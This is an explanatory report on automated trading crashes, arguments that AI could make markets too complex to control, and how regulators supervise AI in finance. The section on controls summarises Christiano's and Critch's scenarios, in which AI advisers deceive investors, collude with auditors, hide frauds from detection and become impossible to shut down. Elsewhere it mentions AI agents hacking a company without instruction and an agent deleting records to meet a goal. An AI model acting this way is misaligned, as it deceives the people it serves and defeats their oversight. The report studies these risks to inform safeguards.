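Investigators took longer to agree on a cause. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published preliminary findings after 12 days. Compliance Week reported that they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and were still pursuing six main hypotheses and findings. Their final report, published on 30 September, described the large sale, the reactions of other programs and the spread of selling between markets (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The next day, in *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010).

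CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on the large sale, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. But those percentages could understate the sale's effect, because fast traders often sell a contract moments after buying it, while this company sold and didn't buy back. The regulators found that the sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

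Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, who use very fast programs to trade many times a day, made the crash worse but didn't cause it. When only a few orders remained at the best price, these traders took them first and then offered to trade at a new price. In a calm market, this makes the price move a few milliseconds sooner. On 6 May, it used up the remaining buyers' orders more quickly. The regulators had based part of their account on an early version of this research, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

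In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, to mislead others about how many people want to buy or sell. Sarao later pleaded guilty. The authorities said his fake sell orders, which the 2010 report had not mentioned, had contributed to the imbalance that day. How much the orders mattered is still disputed.

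### August 2012: a faulty release at one firm

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched that code on.

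The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that the old code had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled that check and nobody had retested it. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the missed server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

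Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old code too. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any control that could block an order. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old code. Nobody acted on them, because the firm hadn't designed them as alerts.

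Knight lost more than $460 million and combined with another trading firm within a year. It also paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013). The official findings took over 14 months, and Knight settled without admitting or denying them, but the cause isn't seriously in dispute. The SEC thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode.

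Knight had an earlier, less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

### October 2014: no single cause

The market for US Treasury securities, the federal government's debt, is the largest and most heavily traded government bond market in the world. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the 10-year Treasury fell from 2.02% to 1.86% between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., then returned to 1.99% by 9:45. The bond's price therefore rose by roughly 1.4% and then lost most of that gain.

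No news explained the swing in yields. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, and yields fell by 0.11 percentage points in the next 25 minutes, while past reactions to such figures suggested a fall of about 0.02 points. But the sharper movement began an hour after the figures came out. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, all of them after major policy news.

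Staff from five government bodies searched the trading records for a cause. The U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) considers several candidates:

- A large order might have started the move, but the staff found no direct link between the price swing and any large trade or order in those 12 minutes.
- Investors might have changed their positions, and some did after the sales figures, but positions changed only modestly during the swing itself.
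- Trading firms might have withdrawn. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while some offered almost nothing for sale. Firms trading at high speed with their own money kept quoting but in smaller amounts.
- Cancelled orders rose sharply and slowed the futures exchange, and more firms than usual ended up trading with themselves. The staff couldn't tell whether either had contributed.

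Standing orders for the 10-year bond were at about 20% of their usual level, so even an ordinary large trade could push the price a long way. That helps explain why the market was fragile, but not why the price rose at 9:33 or reversed at 9:39. The staff called their findings preliminary, and the question stayed open. Five years after the joint report, *Retrospective* (Harkrader and Puglia, 2020) examined the market for mortgage-backed bonds on that day.

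Trading never stopped, and the venues the staff studied canceled no trades. The platforms for trading the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers at the time. Some firms switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand or by telephone until conditions improved.

### Why good records did not give quick answers

The futures exchange's records showed investigators of the flash crash the order of trades within each second, the accounts on both sides of each trade, and which side had started it. No one could have reconstructed a panic on an old trading floor in such detail.

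But a record of every trade doesn't show what would have happened if one trader had acted differently. To decide whether the mutual fund company caused the crash, investigators needed to know how other programs would have behaved if the company had sold more slowly. The Treasury staff faced the same problem and also had only part of the market's records. Knight's failure was easier to explain because the fault was in one firm's software, which people could read.

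Outside experts also need access to the records. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate how much fast traders raised costs for other market makers, but the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out.

Markets recovered from the two flash events long before anyone understood them, so the slow explanations didn't prolong the damage. The delay matters more for preventing another event, because firms and regulators can only guess which rule to change until someone identifies the weakness.

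### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

These episodes are rare, so automation's effects on everyday trading matter too. In 2015, the gap between buying and selling prices in the Treasury market was steady and very low by historical standards, after two decades of growth in electronic trading. In its order penalising Knight, the SEC credits automated trading with faster execution and some lower costs. Kirilenko and colleagues write that technology has greatly reduced the cost of acting as a middleman in each market, though they think the fastest traders keep much of the benefit.

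If automation saves 0.01% on each trade, someone who trades $1 million every working day saves about $25,000 a year. If that person sells $1 million of shares at the bottom of a 5% flash crash, they lose $50,000, or two years of savings. An investor who doesn't need to trade during those few minutes loses nothing. Cheaper trading can therefore benefit most investors while leaving those forced to sell at the wrong moment worse off.

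This comparison assumes that the damage stays small and brief. Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes probably do little harm to markets' ability to direct money and share risk. But the joint staff raised the possibility that whatever improves conditions on average might also cause rare but severe disruptions. Low trading costs in calm years can't settle the question, because we would expect them in either case.

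### What carries over to software that learns

The danger from crowded positions is almost the same when AI makes the investment decisions, because the size of a forced sale doesn't depend on how a fund chose its shares.

A failure like Knight's could also happen with AI, since a firm can install the wrong version of a model as easily as the wrong version of a program. A limit that blocks orders above a certain total would work in both cases, because it doesn't depend on why the software is trading. Having a second technician check the installation, which Knight didn't do, would help less with a model. The technician could confirm that all eight servers have the same model, but not that it will behave sensibly in a market unlike its training data.

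Feedback between programs would be harder to diagnose if the programs had learned their behavior from data. In 2010, investigators could read the selling program's rule, which was to sell 9% of trading volume regardless of price, and see why it was dangerous. A learned program may contain no explicit rule to read. But if the firm has saved the exact version and its inputs, investigators could run it again under different conditions, which they cannot do with a human trader.

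In the final version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to the same trading pattern when prices fell on 6 May, so a regulator who had studied them on the three previous days would have had a fair idea of what they would do. But a program that retrains on its own results might learn from one crash to sell sooner in the next, so its past behaviour would be a poorer guide to what it would do next.

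Spoofing also raises a legal problem. Prosecutors could charge Sarao because he meant to cancel his orders. If a program learned spoofing by itself, as the simulated traders learned to create bubbles, there might be no such intent to prove. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks what could replace proof of intent if no person is behind a financial crime. He starts from an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction.

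### No official finding against AI so far

No official inquiry is known to have found that AI caused or worsened a market crash in 2025 or 2026. The Bank of England's warnings in that period were about what AI traders might do, and Joseph Hall also treats a comparable incident in securities markets as something that hasn't happened yet.

This is only mildly reassuring. Few firms let AI trade by itself, so there has been little opportunity for such a crash. If one happened in late 2026, an inquiry might not report until well into 2027. An inquiry could also miss AI's role. The records from 2010 identified the account behind each trade, and the joint staff in 2015 sorted traders by type of firm, such as bank or hedge fund. Neither the account nor the type of firm would show whether the software that placed an order had learned its strategy or followed a rule that someone wrote.

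## Could markets become too complex for humans to understand?

Markets have always been too complex for anyone to understand fully, and AI will probably make them harder to explain. Losing the ability to correct a market that was going wrong would be more serious, but it is much less certain to happen. The researchers who worry about this have offered scenarios and theoretical models, but no evidence from a real market.

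### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems make better financial decisions than people.
2. Competition rewards the firms that delegate most to them.
3. The systems come to deal mostly with each other.
4. People lose the ability to predict, explain or correct what the market does.
5. People can't safely go back, because they now depend on the systems.

AI already makes better decisions about some loans, such as the car loans in the randomised test, and its abilities are growing quickly. Its advantage is less certain in a crisis, but competition can push funds to delegate anyway. Suppose delegating raises a fund's return by 1 percentage point in a normal year and lowers it by 30 points in a crash that comes about once every 25 years. On average, delegating lowers the fund's return by about a quarter of a point a year. But any given decade has a two-in-three chance of passing without a crash,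 and by then investors may have left a rival that didn't delegate. A rule that bound every fund would remove this competitive pressure.

AI systems don't yet deal mostly with each other, except perhaps in some fast markets. During the flash crash of 2010, trading programs passed the same contracts back and forth, but the borrower on a loan is still a person or a business. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of its output goes to pay workers.

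The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people would lose the ability to correct the market. An exchange can halt two trading programs even if nobody can follow what they are doing. A limit on borrowing also reduces forced sales, regardless of why the programs trade. The argument is incomplete without a reason why such controls would stop working.

Firms can hand automated decisions back to people more easily for an afternoon than for a year. When Treasury prices swung in October 2014, some firms switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand. But during the pandemic, car lenders could move few loans, if any, back to human underwriters. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it, so the skill could become scarce before the AI is ready.

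### Why controls might stop working

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error works well for goals people can measure and badly for goals they can't. It can increase an investor's wealth on paper, for example, without increasing her control over real resources. In his scenario, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. He also describes a sudden version, in which a war or cyberattack pushes some automated systems into conditions unlike their training. Those systems fail and disrupt others, until people can't recover from the damage.

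Finance plays a larger part in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), where automated systems invest on the basis of complicated forecasts and machine-written audits. People can follow the reasoning at first, but later the case for each investment depends on predictions about the whole economy that nobody can assess, so people judge their advisers by whether their account balances rise. One adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist.

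People fix both problems by penalising the systems whenever a fraud comes to light. They add more sensors and audit the auditors, but this also rewards any system that can keep a problem from being reported. Eventually the detection methods break down, and no report shows it. Before then, people could still have shut everything down, but no country could do so alone without falling behind its rivals militarily. Christiano made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so he does not present this scenario as his forecast.

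In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) emphasizes competition. He imagines a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with each other. In one version, banks automate too, because they can't otherwise keep up with the companies' transactions. Governments demand detailed reports on spending, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments can't carry one out without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Which bank automates first matters little, because if one refuses, another takes its business. Making one company or one AI system safe therefore wouldn't change the outcome in this scenario.

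The ending of Critch's story depends on a failure in training as well as on competition. In the story, shareholders can't change their company's course because training has given the systems objectives that nobody intended. If every company's software served its shareholders faithfully, they would still receive the profits and could still change course. Someone who thinks developers will solve this training problem has much less reason to accept Critch's conclusion.

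Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies serve people now because companies need workers and customers, so people can influence them by striking, changing jobs and choosing what to buy. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and so does this influence. In a mild version, people stay rich but make a falling share of economic decisions. In an extreme one, financial markets might move too fast for people to take part and become too complex for them to regulate. The loss of wages and bargaining power gives a clear reason why an economy might stop serving people, but it doesn't show that markets would become too complex to regulate, which the paper raises only as a possibility.

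*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. A market crash could be one such interruption, since governments might respond to large losses by restricting AI trading. Christiano's 2019 post partly answers this objection by suggesting that people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act.

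### How ignorance turns a shock into a panic

Some economists share these worries without assuming that AI systems develop goals of their own. Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, and Lily Bailey argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that widespread use of neural networks could make firms more alike and more closely connected, and that rules written for simpler models would probably fail to deal with the resulting risks. Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann emphasised in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022) that AI learns from past events, while crises often come from something nobody had thought to prepare for. Danielsson and Uthemann later argued that AI could calm a small shock but speed up a serious one, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

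Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek's *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (2013) explains how failing to understand a market can itself cause damage. In the model, which doesn't include AI, banks have lent to each other, and each knows its own borrowers but not the whole network.

Suppose ten banks form a ring, each having lent to the next, and one fails. The bank that lent to it will also fail, the bank that lent to that one will be badly hurt, and the losses will stop there. If every bank knows who lent to whom, those two banks hoard cash and the other seven can buy the assets that troubled banks need to sell. If the banks don't know, the one that lent to the failed bank still knows it is in trouble, but each of the other eight could be next. If they all prepare for the worst, all nine banks hoard cash and nobody buys. Prices then collapse, and banks that were safe may start to fail.

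In good times, a bank needs to know only whether its own borrowers are sound. Once a failure becomes possible, it also needs to know about its borrowers' borrowers, and then about theirs. A market can therefore work well for years while banks understand very little of it, until they suddenly need to understand a lot. If banks shared their data, AI could quickly map who owes money to whom. But the map could also go out of date faster if AI agents moved loans and deposits every few seconds.

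### Flaws that buyers cannot find

Even a complete map of a market might not be enough to understand it. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) showed that a seller could hide bad loans in bundles like those at the centre of the 2008 crisis. Each loan belongs to a class, such as borrowers with similar credit scores in the same region. Everyone can see which classes go into which bundle, but only the bank knows which classes are worthless.

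In a simplified model, even a sound loan defaults half the time, and a bundle pays out unless too many of its loans default. For example, a bundle of 100 loans might pay out unless more than 65 default. If the bank mixes its loans at random and five worthless ones end up in the bundle, the chance that it doesn't pay is about 0.4%. If the bank puts 20 worthless loans in the bundle, the chance is about 11%. A dishonest bank can gather its worthless loans in a few bundles and sell those at the same price as randomly mixed ones.

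A buyer who suspects this has to look for a set of classes that appear together too often in some group of bundles. With 200 classes, of which 20 are worthless, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would need about 50 billion years to check them all. Cleverer methods exist, but Arora and colleagues assume that none is fast enough to find a well-hidden pattern in a large network, which computer scientists call the planted dense subgraph problem. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank cheated even after losing their money.

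The result shows what a seller could do, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to test on historical data. It also depends on an unproven assumption about computation. AI recently overturned a famous assumption of that kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999. OpenAI announced an algorithm that refuted it on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic has also published a refutation. The hypothesis concerned 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of values.

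So far, this does not undermine the assumption about hidden loans. Arora and colleagues did not rely on the ETH, which is about the hardest cases of a problem. They need typical cases to be hard. The new algorithm is also still far too slow to count as efficient. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does no better than trying every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many results built on the ETH hold in slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis from 1990. One of those results is that even roughly locating the densest part of a network is hard in the worst case, though this doesn't settle whether the hidden version is hard.

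The planted clique problem, in which every member of the hidden group is linked to every other, provides more direct support. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of effort have produced no efficient way to find the group when it is much smaller than the square root of the network's size. Research on several broad families of algorithms also suggests that none exists. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites proofs that finding a hidden dense group is, in some settings, at least as hard as finding a planted clique. This is good evidence, but the ETH also had good evidence behind it. Even if the assumption holds for very large networks, a better algorithm might work on bundles of the size banks sell.

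If the assumption is right, it applies to AI as much as to people, so a regulator with an excellent AI system could still miss a rigged bundle.

### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek would have found much of this worry misplaced. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no person or planning office could gather all the knowledge an economy uses, and that prices make this unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and factories use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. On this view, a market of AI traders is no more mysterious than the markets people have relied on for centuries, and it might work better if AI traders put more knowledge into prices.

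Hayek is right that people never understood markets as a whole. Prices can make up for this because each buyer and seller understands a small part. The factory owner in his example can tell whether the tin she bought is any good. In Christiano's 2021 story, investors no longer understand even their own part, because they can't tell whether a reported profit is real. Hayek's argument also works less well in a panic like the one Caballero and Simsek describe. A bank may learn from a low price that an asset is cheap, but not whether the bank itself is about to fail.

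### Four things people may need to know

Understanding a market can mean explaining a past event, forecasting the next one, knowing what an intervention would do, or establishing who is responsible for a loss. AI affects each of these differently.

Past crashes took months or years to explain, and software that learns could make future ones take even longer. If crashes also became more frequent, regulators could fall permanently behind in explaining them.

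Hayek's objection is strongest when applied to price forecasts. People have never been able to forecast market prices reliably, so AI can't take that ability away. Anyone who knew that a share would rise tomorrow would buy it today, and the price would rise at once.

Regulators most need to know what an intervention will do, and they can work out part of this with arithmetic. For example, the bond fund described earlier had borrowed nine-tenths of its money. If a regulator lowered its maximum debt from 90% of the bonds' value to 80%, the fund would have to sell half its bonds, whatever software it used.

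Traders' later reactions are harder to predict. The fund might find a lender outside the regulator's reach. If an exchange halts trading whenever prices fall 7%, a trader caught by one halt may start selling after a 5% fall next time, which makes another halt more likely. People also adapt this way, but software that keeps learning could do so within days, so a regulator's experience of how a rule works would go out of date sooner. This supports a modest version of the argument's weakest step, in which people could still stop or limit a market but would find it harder to steer.

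A legislature could make a firm liable for whatever its trading agent does, even if nobody knows why the agent did it. Courts would need records connecting each trade to a firm. Liability is harder to establish when fifty agents together cause a crash while each stays within its limits, or when nobody can prove that a seller rigged a bundle. Hayek's argument doesn't help in these cases, because people can learn from a price that they have lost money, but not who should compensate them.

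### Could AI explain the market to people?

If markets become too complex for people to understand, AI might explain them. It could read every trade, test thousands of possible causes and describe the most likely ones in plain language. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives reasons to expect that people would need such help. AI systems would be numerous and fast, and would have seen far more data about their fields than any person. Today, people often have to understand a field quite well before they can apply AI to it, but AI may take over that task too.

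His 2021 story includes AI explainers that eventually fail. For a while, watchdog systems explain real dangers and people act on the warnings, but later people can no longer tell a real warning from an invented one. Some AI auditors always report that nothing is wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand.

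People would need a way to test an AI explainer that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds. They could ask it to predict the effects of small rule changes, then compare its predictions with what happens. Building confidence this way takes a long time. An explainer that got 20 out of 20 predictions right could still have a true error rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and all 20 tests might have taken place in calm markets. The explainer should also differ from the systems it explains. Even language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so an explainer could miss the same problems as the trading systems.

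Warnings are sometimes much easier to check than reassurance. If an AI system finds a rigged set of loan bundles, it can list the classes and bundles involved, and an analyst can confirm the pattern by counting. The analyst can't check a report that no bundle is rigged in the same way. Arora and colleagues note that computer scientists believe there is no simple way to prove that a network contains no hidden dense group. But they show that, in their simple setting, a seller can design bundles that nobody can rig in this way, so a buyer would not have to trust an explainer's word that they were safe.

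## How do governments supervise AI in finance?

Governments supervise AI in finance mainly by checking how each firm manages its models. This works fairly well for a credit model that a bank built itself and rarely changes. It works less well for AI agents and models bought from other companies, and it can miss risks that arise only when many firms' systems react to each other. Most of the new guidance on AI agents is voluntary, and authorities still have little data on how similar firms' systems are.

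### How banks control their models

Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or used incorrectly. In 2011, American regulators first issued guidance on how banks should manage it. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Suppose a bank builds a boosted tree model for small business loans. The bank adds it to an inventory that describes each of its models in enough detail to show what could go wrong. Before the bank uses the model to make loans, people with no stake in its success validate it by questioning its assumptions and data and comparing its predictions with what happened to past borrowers. They need the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and enough influence to get it fixed. Once the model is in use, staff monitor its results. The bank also names who is responsible for each of these jobs.

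Monitoring a lending model depends on having enough loan results. If the model predicts a default risk of 8%, the bank expects about 80 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, and bad luck alone would rarely take the number above 97. If the true risk is 12%, a warning set to go off above 97 defaults would do so about 99% of the time. A small bank with 100 such loans would need to set its warning at more than 13 defaults to keep false alarms about as rare, and it would miss the problem about two times in three.

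### Models that are bought in, change often or act on their own

A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data, which makes validation harder. The bank can still compare the model's predictions with what its own borrowers do, as the American regulators recommend. But it can't search the supplier's data for hidden errors that would mislead every other customer too. A bank's inventory of its AI also becomes unreliable when suppliers add AI to ordinary office software. *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB by the campaign group Better Markets, warns that firms will struggle to keep a complete list of the AI they use.

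Frequent model updates undermine monitoring. If a supplier replaces its model every three months and the bank makes one-year loans, the bank never has a full year of results for the version it is using. It can test each new version on old loans, but those tests won't show how the version performs under current conditions.

An AI agent is harder to validate than a model that only produces a number, because it takes a series of actions. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of six steps can follow a million different sequences, so 10,000 tests would cover at most 1% of them. Agents also make it harder to decide who is liable for a mistake. Better Markets wants a named senior person at the bank to be accountable for every high-risk use, even when the bank bought the system or can't explain what it did.

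### The American guidance that leaves out agents

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance covers statistical models and established kinds of machine learning, including boosted trees. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance can therefore cover only part of how a bank handles a loan application. If an agent collects the plumber's documents, runs the bank's tree model and drafts a refusal, the guidance covers the tree model but not the agent that chose the model's inputs.

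The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) criticizes the regulators for giving banks guidance on the models people understand best and none on those they understand least. It adds that novelty and complexity are the same qualities the 2011 guidance treated as signs of higher risk. The group wants the regulators to adapt the guidance to agents instead of exempting agents from it.

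The regulators argue for flexibility because banks differ, and a practice that works at one may fail at another. They let each bank choose suitable controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had complained that the 2011 guidance was poorly suited to modern AI and delayed useful fraud-detection tools, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

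Some bankers, however, would rather build on existing guidance than start over. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* calls many principles of model risk management a good starting point for generative and agentic AI. Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have some of the tools they need.

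Better Markets is right that a system's novelty is a poor reason to leave it out of risk guidance. But deleting the footnote would change little by itself, because banks can depart from SR 26-2 without criticism and the guidance's methods don't fit AI agents well.

The agencies also said they would issue a request for information about AI to banks and the public "in the near future", according to the OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In mid-August, four months later, Better Markets was still describing the request as a promise.

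### What the OCC means by "super intelligence"

In November, the OCC went further on its own and announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). Following a recent presidential executive order, the OCC uses this term for everything that American law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes even an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Researchers usually use the term for a system far more capable than any person. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents because SR 26-2 already covers older models.

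The framework groups sixteen topics into six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to an imaginary agent that handles van loans.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is allowed to do | It may draft an offer but not send money |
| Risk | The consequences if it goes wrong | It could refuse sound borrowers, and the bank might never find out |
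| Control | What prevents harmful actions | A loan officer approves every refusal |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | The head of business lending gets a weekly report |
| Resilience | How the bank copes with a failure | Staff can process applications by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls work | Auditors check that officers read the files |

The OCC suggests sorting systems into risk tiers by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. Like Han, and like Hsu and colleagues, it gives these factors more weight than technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may rank as riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

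Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains how the OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. If one employee watches an agent that decides 600 applications an hour, she has six seconds for each, so she would have little practical ability to notice a bad decision even if she has the authority to stop it.

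The framework is not binding on banks. According to Morrison Foerster, it sets no enforceable standards and doesn't establish what supervisors expect. Much of it describes what a bank "may" do. It could still influence banks, since they now know what an examiner might ask about. But it applies only to institutions that the OCC supervises, which excludes hedge funds and many online lenders. Better Markets told the FSB that much of the fastest and least supervised use of agents is at firms that aren't banks.

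### Trading and investment advice

Outside banking, the SEC can already apply some general rules to AI. The rule it enforced against Knight Capital requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits, including orders from AI agents. Better Markets notes that the SEC has also charged investment advisers with making false claims about their use of AI, known as "AI washing". For example, an adviser might say that AI picks its clients' shares when it doesn't.

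Neither power covers what a trading system learns. A group of algorithms could stop competing, as in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, even if every order stayed within its limit and every firm described its software honestly. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule against conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

Better Markets wants public companies to report their use of AI in a standard format so that investors can compare companies. That would help investors spot exaggerated claims, but it wouldn't show regulators which positions the AI systems hold.

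### The British argument over "wait and see"

In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April 2026, the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

According to the letter, the Bank issued principles for model risk management in 2023 that apply to any technology but include points specific to AI. It also made AI one of its priorities for supervising banks in 2026. An industry taskforce it supports has written two scenarios in which attackers use AI, so that firms can test their defences. A separate group of outside experts is studying dependence on shared suppliers and how AI could spread trouble between markets.

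Most of this is research, discussion or guidance, with no new binding rules for AI. The Bank argues that its existing rules are flexible enough and says it will act if AI adoption makes that necessary. That is reasonable, since core financial decisions involve little advanced AI so far. But the Bank also thinks the risks could grow quickly, so it may have less time to write a rule than it usually needs.

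The committee also asked for AI-specific stress tests. In a stress test, a regulator describes a crisis and estimates whether firms would survive it. The Bank agreed that such tests are valuable and said it would build AI scenarios into its wider testing, but it did not promise a separate AI test.

The Bank's simulations of AI trading agents could also test whether changing the agents' goals reduces herding. For example, an agent rewarded only for profit might sell everything in a falling market, but it might sell more slowly if it were also penalized for pushing the price down. Even if this worked in simulation, regulators would still have to get firms to adopt the penalty, and a firm would have little reason to do so if its rivals didn't.

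### Power over shared suppliers

Banks can't easily supervise a cloud company that is much larger than they are. Britain's critical third parties regime lets financial regulators oversee a supplier directly once the Treasury designates it as critical. The regulators published detailed rules in November 2024. The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and said it was unclear why the government had been so slow.

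The Bank of England replied that officials were still gathering evidence. By then, about seventeen months after the rules came out, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The "wait and see" charge seems fair here, though it applies more to the Treasury than to the Bank. The European Union moved sooner. In November 2025 its financial supervisors named their first group of critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

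Designation mainly protects against outages and disruption. A supplier could keep its service running without interruption and still provide a model that makes fifty lenders underestimate the same risk. To find that fault, a supervisor would have to examine the model's predictions as well as the supplier's reliability.

### What authorities cannot yet measure

The FSB surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses. A large majority of respondents collected data on how financial firms use AI. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often.

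Governments knew much less about the risks. Few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Some of those only asked firms how herding ranked against other dangers, though a firm has no way of knowing how many others are using its strategy.

Authorities also define AI differently, and so do firms. The FSB found that firms are inconsistent in how they classify models they have bought and slightly adjusted. If two banks did this with the same model, one might report it as bought from a supplier and the other as built in-house. A supervisor who counted only the first would underestimate how much the industry depends on that supplier.

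Measuring how critical a supplier is can be harder still. Suppose fifty banks use one AI supplier, and each reports that it could move to a competitor within a week. If the supplier fails and the competitor can take on only five banks a week, moving all fifty will take ten weeks. The banks answered honestly, but none of them accounted for the others moving at the same time. The FSB accepts that surveys may not be enough to assess this risk.

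Public data can cheaply fill some gaps in what supervisors know about AI use. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks, and researchers can count job advertisements and patents that mention it. These sources show roughly where firms are adopting AI, but not whether they use it to write emails or to decide who gets a mortgage. The Census survey also covers the largest financial firms unevenly.

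### Twelve voluntary practices

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed twelve practices for financial firms that use AI. Four concern the whole organisation, such as the responsibility of a firm's board for AI and the need to keep skills up to date. The other eight concern particular systems and cover areas such as model choice, data checks, human oversight, security and suppliers. The consultation version of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls the practices a "menu" and states that they are not an international standard. A small firm can choose just the ones that fit its risks.

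The FSB published the final version on 15 October, with tougher advice on agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible because a manager can usually rely on a new employee, but shouldn't rely on an agent, to understand that "reduce overdue loans" doesn't mean deleting the records.

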